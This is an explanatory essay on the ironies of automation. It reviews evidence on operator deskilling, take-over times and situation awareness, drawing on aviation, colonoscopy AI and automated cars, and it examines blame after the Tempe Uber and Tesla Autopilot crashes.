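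The copilots suddenly had to fly by hand, in some turbulence and near the aircraft's limits at that altitude. One speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and another for up to a minute. The job was easy in one respect, because the flight controls would still hold the aircraft almost level if nobody touched them. The pilot mainly had to keep the wings level with gentle movements and then follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

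The copilot who was flying moved his control stick almost fully from side to side, and the aircraft rolled back and forth. The BEA attributes this to surprise and the time he needed to adapt to handling the aircraft at high altitude. He also pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, but he didn't lower the nose enough.

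Starting 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, but the copilot at the controls selected full thrust and kept pulling up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

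BEA found that neither copilot had trained at high altitude to fly by hand or to use the unreliable-airspeed procedure. They had practised the procedure in a simulator some months earlier, but without the many messages that appeared on the real flight. They had trained for stalls only in basic flight school and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, in which they knew the stall was coming. BEA also found that the industry's safety model was based on the assumption that pilots would keep the ability to recognise and respond to an approaching stall, although most of them would meet one only a few times in their careers.

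Other findings concern the displays and the stall warning. The displays showed no message that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The flight director kept disappearing and reappearing, and at times it directed the pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning was only a sound, with nothing on the speed display to confirm it. It also stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid. At one point the pilot correctly lowered the nose, and the warning started again.

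The investigators did not say how much each problem contributed. They found that in the earlier flights they examined, where airspeed readings had also been lost while cruising, no crew had applied the emergency manoeuvre and almost all those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant. This makes it unlikely that these copilots were unusually bad pilots. Better displays might have helped them, but someone with more feel for how the aircraft handles at that height would probably not have pulled up so hard.

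The copilots in this accident had learned stall recovery years earlier and had hardly practised it since, which fits the often-cited view that they lost their skills to automation. That view doesn't explain their difficulty with hand-flying at high altitude, because nobody had taught them to do it.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

A study of Polish doctors compares the same people before and after they began using automation, which none of the pilot studies does. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

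Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. All 19 doctors were veterans, with an average of 27.6 years of experience.

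| Examinations without AI | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

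The study was observational and used existing records. Every clinic introduced the AI at about the same time and none went without it, so other changes that winter could have affected the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained significant after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

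Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI in the later period, and it would be strange for people with decades of experience to lose a skill in three months while using it that often. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to the machine pointing things out. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients examined without AI would be worse off either way.

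The result also matters for judging the AI itself. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors in such a trial worked with AI on some days and without it on others, and this lowered their unassisted rate by 6 points, only about 2 of the 8 points would be an improvement on their rate before the AI was introduced.

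Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such drop in a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences was significant. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, draws a similarly reassuring conclusion from a study by Okumura and colleagues.

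The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish result, although it was larger and its researchers planned it in advance. Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the growths the Polish doctors missed may have been small, since the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. The AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while it was on. Perhaps they never relied on it, and so had no reason to get worse without it.

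### Skills that people never acquire

When Bainbridge wrote, the people monitoring automated plants were former manual operators. She reported some concern that the plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, which later generations could not be expected to have. She offered no data, and the claim is hard to test because researchers cannot assign people to a generation in an experiment.

The pilot studies partly support this claim. All 16 pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues said they had practised hand-flying a great deal in their early training, and the researchers warn that their findings may not hold if future training puts less emphasis on it. The reassuring hand-flying result may apply only to pilots trained that way. The 1998 study of engine malfunctions, described earlier, also fits the claim, since it partly blamed the disappearance of pilots who had started out as flight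 engineers.

If recent practice matters more than a career spent on less automated aircraft, as Ebbatson's results suggest, former manual operators lose some of their advantage well before they retire, which limits how much they can contribute. Age was also a poor guide to a pilot's background, because some senior pilots had spent almost their entire careers on highly automated aircraft, while some young ones had come from small airlines that flew older models.

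The crew of Air France 447 included pilots from both generations. The captain had flown many older types, including the Caravelle, a jet designed in the 1950s, but both copilots had started their airline careers on the highly automated Airbus A320. BEA found that pilot training did not make up for a lack of experience on conventional aircraft. The captain did not recognise the stall either, but when he returned to the cockpit the aircraft was already falling and the stall warning kept stopping and starting. We therefore can't tell from the accident whether his background would have helped if he had been at the controls from the beginning.

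A researcher can detect a lost skill by testing the same person twice. If the person never acquired the skill, the score won't fall, so the researcher should instead compare them with similar people who learned without the machine.

The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial show the difficulty. Each had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies beforehand. They found a polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after it was removed. After adjusting for differences between patients and other factors, Pedersen and colleagues found no difference between the first and last figures, and concluded that the AI had caused neither learning nor deskilling. But doctors at this stage might have been expected to improve during the trial even without AI, and no group of similar doctors went without it, so the trial could have missed an effect if the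 AI slowed their learning. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with AI and doctors trained conventionally, and reported that the AI-trained group performed better in later colonoscopies. However, the study used past records and included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have produced much of the difference.

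A benefit for learners would be consistent with Bainbridge's theory that people learn through use and feedback. An AI that marks a polyp the trainee has just overlooked gives immediate feedback, and the trainee still has to steer the camera and examine the spot. The temperature controller at the dye plant, by contrast, gives its operator neither practice nor feedback. When the last worker who ran the feed by hand retires and a newcomer takes over at the screen, the plant loses that skill, even though yearly tests would show no decline in any individual operator.

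## The expectation that the operator can understand the situation and act in time

An operator who notices a fault and has kept every skill still needs to know what state the process is in and how it got there. A designer who counts on a quick take-over assumes the operator already knows this or can learn it from the displays in time.

### Working storage

Bainbridge used the term "working storage" for what operators keep in mind about a process while they control it. She distinguished it from the short-term memory people use for a telephone number. Working storage consists mostly of the operator's own predictions and decisions, kept because they will be useful later, and contains few raw readings. An operator at the dye plant might think, "the batch ran cold at two o'clock, so I have to be careful with the feed".

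Building up this picture takes time. Bainbridge observed that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they are due to take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. She gave no figures for how many did this, or for how well operators performed without it. The habit shows why this problem is separate from the loss of skill. These operators controlled the plant by hand for a living and might have run it the day before, but they still needed to learn what had happened since.

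Suppose workers feed the dye reactor 100 kg of acid an hour, and at 35 °C the acid reacts as fast as it arrives. One batch has stayed at 35 °C all afternoon. Another spent an hour at 25 °C, when only 60 kg reacted, and has just returned to 35 °C. The temperature and feed rate are now the same in both, but the second batch contains an extra 40 kg of unreacted acid, which can release heat on top of that from the fresh feed. An expert who walks in now can't tell from those readings which batch is which. A chart of the afternoon's temperatures would show the difference, if the expert had time to interpret it.

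Bainbridge concluded that an operator who has to act quickly can do so only on minimal information. How much this matters depends on how quickly the process fails. If it can safely be left for several minutes, the operator has time to catch up. If it fails within seconds and without warning, even an operator who understood the situation perfectly would be too slow, so Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. In between, well-practised manual responses may "buy time". Missing working storage probably does the most harm in this middle range, where only an operator who had already been following the process could act in time.

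Later researchers have mostly studied the problem as a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening in a process, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Researchers often measure it by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions. An operator who is out of the loop lacks both situation awareness and working storage. The two ideas overlap, although working storage places more emphasis on the operator's own decisions.

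### Controlling and monitoring compared

If controlling a system keeps people informed about it, they should notice a change sooner when controlling it than when watching it. *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) tested this with five student pilots, who either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched a simulated autopilot do it. The researchers adjusted the autopilot to be about as accurate as each student. Occasionally, the computer changed how the cursor responded, making it harder to control, and the students had to pull a trigger when they noticed. If they didn't pull it within six seconds, the cursor returned to normal.

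All five students reacted faster when they were steering, but they missed more of the changes. In trials without a second task, they caught on average about 48% while steering and 69% while watching. They gave slightly fewer false alarms while steering, and on a measure that combined hits and false alarms, they were only slightly less accurate. Wickens and Kessel judged steering better overall, which is reasonable if a second's delay matters more than a missed fault.

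Wickens and Kessel thought the students who steered detected faults faster because they could feel their own corrections change, a clue that monitors don't have. But those corrections can also keep the cursor on target, which hides the visible sign of a fault in much the same way as an automatic controller does.

Earlier studies had contradicted each other. Laurence Young found that monitors took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which Ephrath and Curry got the opposite result when 15 professional pilots landed a simulator in zero visibility. The pilots missed failures only in the direction of movement they were controlling by hand, never in one that the autopilot controlled. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling helps if it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them, and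 otherwise just adds work. Gawron finds this plausible but calls the research sparse and contradictory.

In an experiment with 18 participants, Kessel and Wickens (1982) found that people who had first controlled the system became better at detecting changes when they later only monitored it. Practice at monitoring did not help people who later took control. These results fit Bainbridge's worry about operators who have only ever monitored, but they have more to do with lasting knowledge of how a system behaves than with working storage. The trials in the 1977 experiment lasted only 150 seconds each, so participants had little history to lose track of.

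A 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris comes closer to Bainbridge's point. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The program gave no help, gave advice, acted if the person agreed, acted unless the person objected, or decided everything. Then it failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

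After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The full-automation group could report the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing of information. The experiment was too short for skills to fade, so it is good evidence that being out of the loop causes problems even without skill loss. However, choosing a route is a simple task, and the situation did not get worse while the participants thought about it.

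### How quickly drivers take over

Most of the recent data come from cars, because many designs rely on drivers who have stopped driving to start again at short notice. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people use a driving simulator in which the car drove itself. The participants either monitored the car or read a newspaper until the system prompted them to resume control. The simulated situations were not dangerous, and participants could take as long as they liked to resume control.

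Drivers in a simulator needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. Drivers who were reading a newspaper were slower on average, and their times varied more. The requests to take over came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, so these drivers had given up control for less than a minute and knew that another request was coming. Times might well vary more among drivers who have watched a film for an hour.

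Stanton concluded that designers should accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median. Even if 999 drivers in 1,000 respond in time, a fleet that makes 100,000 requests a day will have 100 late responses a day. The ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 normally allows would have been too short for the slowest driver in this study, though that driver had no reason to hurry.

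*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The table gives some of the differences found between conditions within the same study.

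| Comparison | Change in average time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, against not holding one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| More time available, against less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Second take-over, against the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound as an alert, against a visual alert alone | 1.41 seconds faster |

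The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of available time matters most for interpreting the other results, because drivers who have longer take longer, perhaps to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. An average time therefore reflects what drivers chose to do as well as what they could do, so a designer can't conclude from the overall mean that three seconds is enough.

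Most of the studies tested the same people in more than one condition, so practice also makes drivers look better in the laboratory than they would be in a first emergency on the road. Nearly all the studies used simulators. Zhang and colleagues point out that some studies left out drivers who never responded, which makes the average response time too low. The average and the spread rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the typical driver probably also produce more very slow drivers. But crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish a safe amount of warning.

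These times measure only how long drivers take to make their first response. Many studies counted a response once the steering wheel had turned by two degrees or the brake pedal had moved by 10%. A driver can do either within two seconds and still not know whether there is a car in the next lane. Some experiments found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering severely. An earlier review of eleven studies found that longer warning times led to slower but better take-overs. A short take-over time therefore doesn't show that the driver took over safely, and it can be a sign of a rushed, dangerous response.

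A driver can probably rebuild working storage more quickly than a process operator can, because much of the situation is visible through the windscreen. Even so, drivers took about half a second longer on average when there was other traffic, and Zhang and colleagues think the drivers needed the extra time to look around and assess the situation.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

In the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people who made part of the decision themselves coped better when the program failed. If this holds generally, each additional task that designers automate improves normal operation but leaves the operator less able to take over.

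Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given task or handled later stages in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They then calculated rank correlations between automation and performance, where +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, −1 that it always got worse, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

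With more automation, performance improved while the automation worked (an average of +0.51 across 16 studies) but declined after it failed and people had to work by hand (−0.34 across nine). Situation awareness also declined (−0.29). Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther.

Operators' performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when the automation began to choose actions as well as analyse information. In the six studies that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the correlation for this measure was −0.90. That number has had some influence on design advice, but only two of the six studies measured performance after a failure. The analysis also counted only whether each difference was statistically significant, so it doesn't show how much worse operators became.

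Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that most of the experiments tested students on tasks they could learn in a few hours. Only four of the 18 used other participants, and only one of those four measured a return to manual control. That experiment tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of the amount of automation on anything it measured.

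Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a complete control room and plant. They compared four levels of automation for carrying out procedures. More automation did not affect routine performance or workload, and it improved situation awareness, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They then reported a direct test of the prediction, also with expert operators in a nuclear simulator, in a paper whose title states their conclusion, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020).

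Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation) that the simulation, measures and results were too weak to support such a conclusion. To test the effect properly, researchers have to make automation fail after operators have come to rely on it, then compare how well they cope with different degrees of automation. The nuclear results that Jamieson and Skraaning first published included no figure for this. The dispute has since moved on to what should count as an automation failure in an experiment.

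*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) studied a complex control task in a realistic setting and found that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions. But handling a disruption with the automation's help is much easier than handling the loss of the automation, so these results don't settle whether operators could understand the situation and act in time if the automation failed.

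The lumberjack effect is fairly well supported for simple tasks and people with little training. There are too few results on experts in complex plants to show whether it holds for them. Experts may know enough about a plant to follow what the automation is doing without controlling it, which students can't do after a morning's practice. If so, the effect would be weakest among today's experienced operators and could get stronger as people without manual experience replace them, but nobody has tested this.

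### Norman's objection

In his 1990 essay *The 'problem' with automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued instead that the trouble comes from inadequate feedback, not from too much automation. One of his examples was the China Airlines 747 described earlier, whose autopilot compensated for a failed engine without drawing the crew's attention to how much it was correcting.

Norman asked readers to imagine a captain who gives control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain is equally out of the loop in both cases. But a first officer who had to keep turning the control wheel further to the left would say so, and the captain would start to look for a cause. Norman thought automation was at an awkward intermediate stage, able to take over the work but not to comment on it as a colleague would. He wanted designers to make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

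Poor feedback can cause mode confusion, in which an operator thinks the automation is in one mode when it is in another, so an instruction has an unintended effect. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots, a typical approach speed, the aircraft would have descended about 850 feet a minute. A presentation by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, lists the accident as a possible mode error in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, almost four times as fast.

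The pilots used the same knob to set an angle or a rate, and a separate button determined which one the number meant. The display showed "−3.3" for the angle and "−33" for the rate. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of the rate. This was the kind of remedy Norman had in mind, because it made the modes easier to tell apart without changing the amount of automation.

This sort of error is easy to make in a modern cockpit. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US working group which found that several airlines tried to teach pilots a simple scale of automation levels and then abandoned it. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, flight director, automatic thrust and flight management computer separately or in combination. A pilot who returns to hand-flying after a fault therefore has to know which of them are still active.

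Bainbridge agreed with much of this, and she called for automation to fail in obvious ways. But in her account, the operator's picture of the situation consists largely of their own predictions and decisions, which no display can supply. Norman thought a person who did not make the decisions could still be well informed, as the captain is with a talkative first officer.

An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would train three groups of operators equally well, then have one run a process by hand while the other two watched a machine run it. One group of monitors would have ordinary displays. The other would also get the information a good colleague would mention, such as how hard the machine was working and what it was about to do. All three groups would then have to handle the same unexpected fault by hand. If Norman is right, the well-informed monitors should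 do about as well as the manual group. If Bainbridge is right, they should do better than the other monitors but worse than the manual group, at least until they have had time to think.

Existing studies cover parts of this design and support each account on different points. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study in which pilots missed 39 of 216 failures when the autopilot stopped controlling, but 5 of 216 when it drifted. A caution light reduced the misses. Better feedback helps people notice that something is wrong, as Norman would expect.

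It may do less for understanding. In the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, participants knew the facts but not what they meant. Gawron also describes a 2000 study by Kerstholt and Passenier, in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults with one of two support systems. One system diagnosed the fault by itself, and the other made the students enter the relevant values. Both gave the same advice, yet students took more wrong actions with the fully automatic one. When the researchers removed the systems, the students who had entered values solved problems in a more structured way. These results favour Bainbridge, since students given the same advice did not perform equally well.

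Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested displays that show what the automation is doing. The displays improved performance when the automation controlled individual components of a plant. A third experiment did not show the same benefits for automation that carried out procedures. Perhaps operators can read the position of an automatic valve from a display more easily than the reasons behind a long sequence of actions. Designers have good reason to provide the feedback Norman asked for, but they shouldn't assume that it makes an operator who is monitoring the automation as ready to act as one who was already in control.

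### Level 3 cars in 2026

Level 3 cars depend on the expectation that a person can return from another activity and take over in time. Few are on the road. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, for use on certain motorways in good conditions. The first German version worked in heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h, and a later one worked at up to 95 km/h. In December 2025 China approved two Level 3 models for limited use, one in Beijing at up to 80 km/h and one in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h.

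Mercedes-Benz then left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class that it presented in January 2026, after weak demand and high costs. It turned to a more widely usable Level 2 system, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. Level 2 drivers should be more aware of the current traffic, and in the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, they took over in 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds at higher levels. But a Level 2 car may make a mistake without first giving a take-over request, so drivers have to notice the mistake themselves, which means monitoring automation that nearly always works.

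## The expectation that the operator will answer for failures

If a Level 2 car makes a mistake its driver doesn't notice and somebody dies, the police will probably investigate the driver first. Pilots and control-room workers are in a similar position, since they are usually the last people who could have prevented an accident. Bainbridge wrote that skilled operators know they can take over if they have to. Without that skill, she thought the job was one of the worst types, because it is "very boring but very responsible" and gives the operator no chance to acquire or keep the qualities that the responsibility demands.

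### Morale, status and health

Bainbridge described a plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual unless managers were there. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, but did not say why the operators did it. They may have been bored or proud of their skill, or they may have wanted to practice for a duty the rules gave them, even though practicing this way broke the rules.

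Skill also gives workers status, both at work and outside it. Bainbridge wrote that people find it hard to accept a job that automation has reduced to monitoring, and that they may insist on high pay as the last symbol of their old status, even though the content of the job no longer justifies it. Her point about pay is open to question, because operators have no less responsibility than when they did more manual work, and employers often pay for responsibility as well as skill.

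Bainbridge's evidence on health came from a preliminary study that Ekkers and colleagues published in 1979. Operators reported less stress and better health where the process was complex but easy to control and the information about it was coherent. They reported more stress and worse health where the process changed quickly and they often had to take actions they could not perform directly at the control panel. Operators with more varied activities also reported a stronger feeling of achievement. These findings are only correlations, and they are not evidence against automation itself, since Ekkers and colleagues found the same benefit whether people or adequate automatic equipment kept the process under control. Bainbridge added that stress leads to errors, while poor health and low job satisfaction lead to absenteeism, so employers have practical reasons to care about operators' well-being.

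### Responsibility and the means to meet it

Bainbridge was describing a bad job and did not discuss blame, but her complaint suggests that it is fair to hold someone responsible for preventing a failure only if they have the means to prevent it. Most people would probably accept this principle. For an operator, the means include information, time, skill and the authority to act.

Imagine two operators at the dye plant whose reactors both explode. The first had two hours to stop the feed after an alarm warned that the batch was too cold, but was watching a film with headphones on. The second was watching the screen carefully, but the alarm sounded two minutes before the reaction ran away, and anyone would have needed ten minutes to find the cause.

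Under the principle, the second operator is not to blame at all. The designer decided when the alarm would sound, so a company that disciplines this operator punishes the wrong person, and the next operator will fail in the same way.

The first operator is a harder case. This person had the information and plenty of time, but the job was to watch a screen on which almost nothing happens, which people can't do reliably for long. If attention is one of the means of doing the job, the company may have asked for something it had made very difficult to give. That argument applies much better to an operator whose mind wanders after forty minutes than to one who brings a film to work. But the designer has to plan for both, because the feed continues in either case.

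### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This often happens to people like the second operator. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash and absorbs the force to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

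Elish's first example is Three Mile Island. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another reading, which misled them. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described such systemic problems, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

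Her second example is Air France 447. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned only further down that Airbus had recognised that the speed probes could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also points to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying a computer does.

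Elish herself raises one objection to the idea of moral crumple zones, which is that the operator doesn't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the public didn't hear about the accidents until almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way to tell that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients who felt pain. She expects moral crumple zones to appear mostly right after a highly publicised accident.

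She also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since nobody can usefully hold a machine to account. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their headlines, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the idea some support. The researchers asked people to divide the blame for imaginary crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. When only one of the two had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less. Blame therefore depended on who had made an error, but a human error seems to draw attention away from a machine's.

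Another difficulty is that "limited control" can describe operators with very different amounts of control. Elish applies the concept to the Tempe crash, where the operator could probably have stopped the car.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor it. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

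| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
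| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and withholds braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The system detected the woman early enough but could not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's training prepared operators for them.

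Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. Whenever a situation called for very hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the system's maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, it did not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

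When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and had about 22 metres to go. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres. Instant full braking might therefore just have prevented the collision, and braking slightly later would have made it much less severe. A machine could conceivably have braked that quickly, but a person who had only just noticed the danger could not. By the time the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from the woman.

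Volvo's emergency braking system might have helped, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator didn't have to wait for the system, so her case differs from that of the attentive operator who has no time. She had a clear view of the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. That is fairly short at night without an alert, but probably enough for most people who were watching, especially with their hands just above the wheel and a foot over the brake, as Uber required.

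The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had put it at the bottom of the centre console, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards that spot. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contradicted this.

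Uber had made this behaviour easy to get away with. The test cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Managers usually checked because somebody had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, which let it run more cars. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and had received an award for her performance.

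The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and handling of complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Arizona prosecuted the operator but not Uber. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault", a remark Elish quotes as an early sign of where the blame would go. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

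She fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only in part. She had more control than anyone else in those last seconds and chose not to use it, so she did not merely absorb somebody else's blame. But punishing her did nothing about two problems at Uber: its engineers had made her the main protection in an emergency, and its managers had evidence that people in her job used their phones.

A designer in Uber's position should measure the operator's attention. Managers hadn't checked at random, so the 18 violations did not show how often operators looked away. Random checks of the recordings would have given a usable estimate. The designer should also keep other protections running until good evidence shows that the operator can replace them. Uber did much of this afterwards. It put two people in each car again, monitored operators' attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and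 removed the one-second delay.

### The Tesla verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road. When he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, the car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

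In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums are Tesla's third of the compensation, which implies a total of about $129 million. The other $200 million of the verdict against Tesla was punitive damages, meant to punish the company and deter others. McGee had already settled with the Benavides family for an undisclosed sum.

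The driver's conduct was at least as bad as the Uber operator's. He was speeding, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. Tesla (2025) argued that he alone caused the crash and noted that he had admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. It added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

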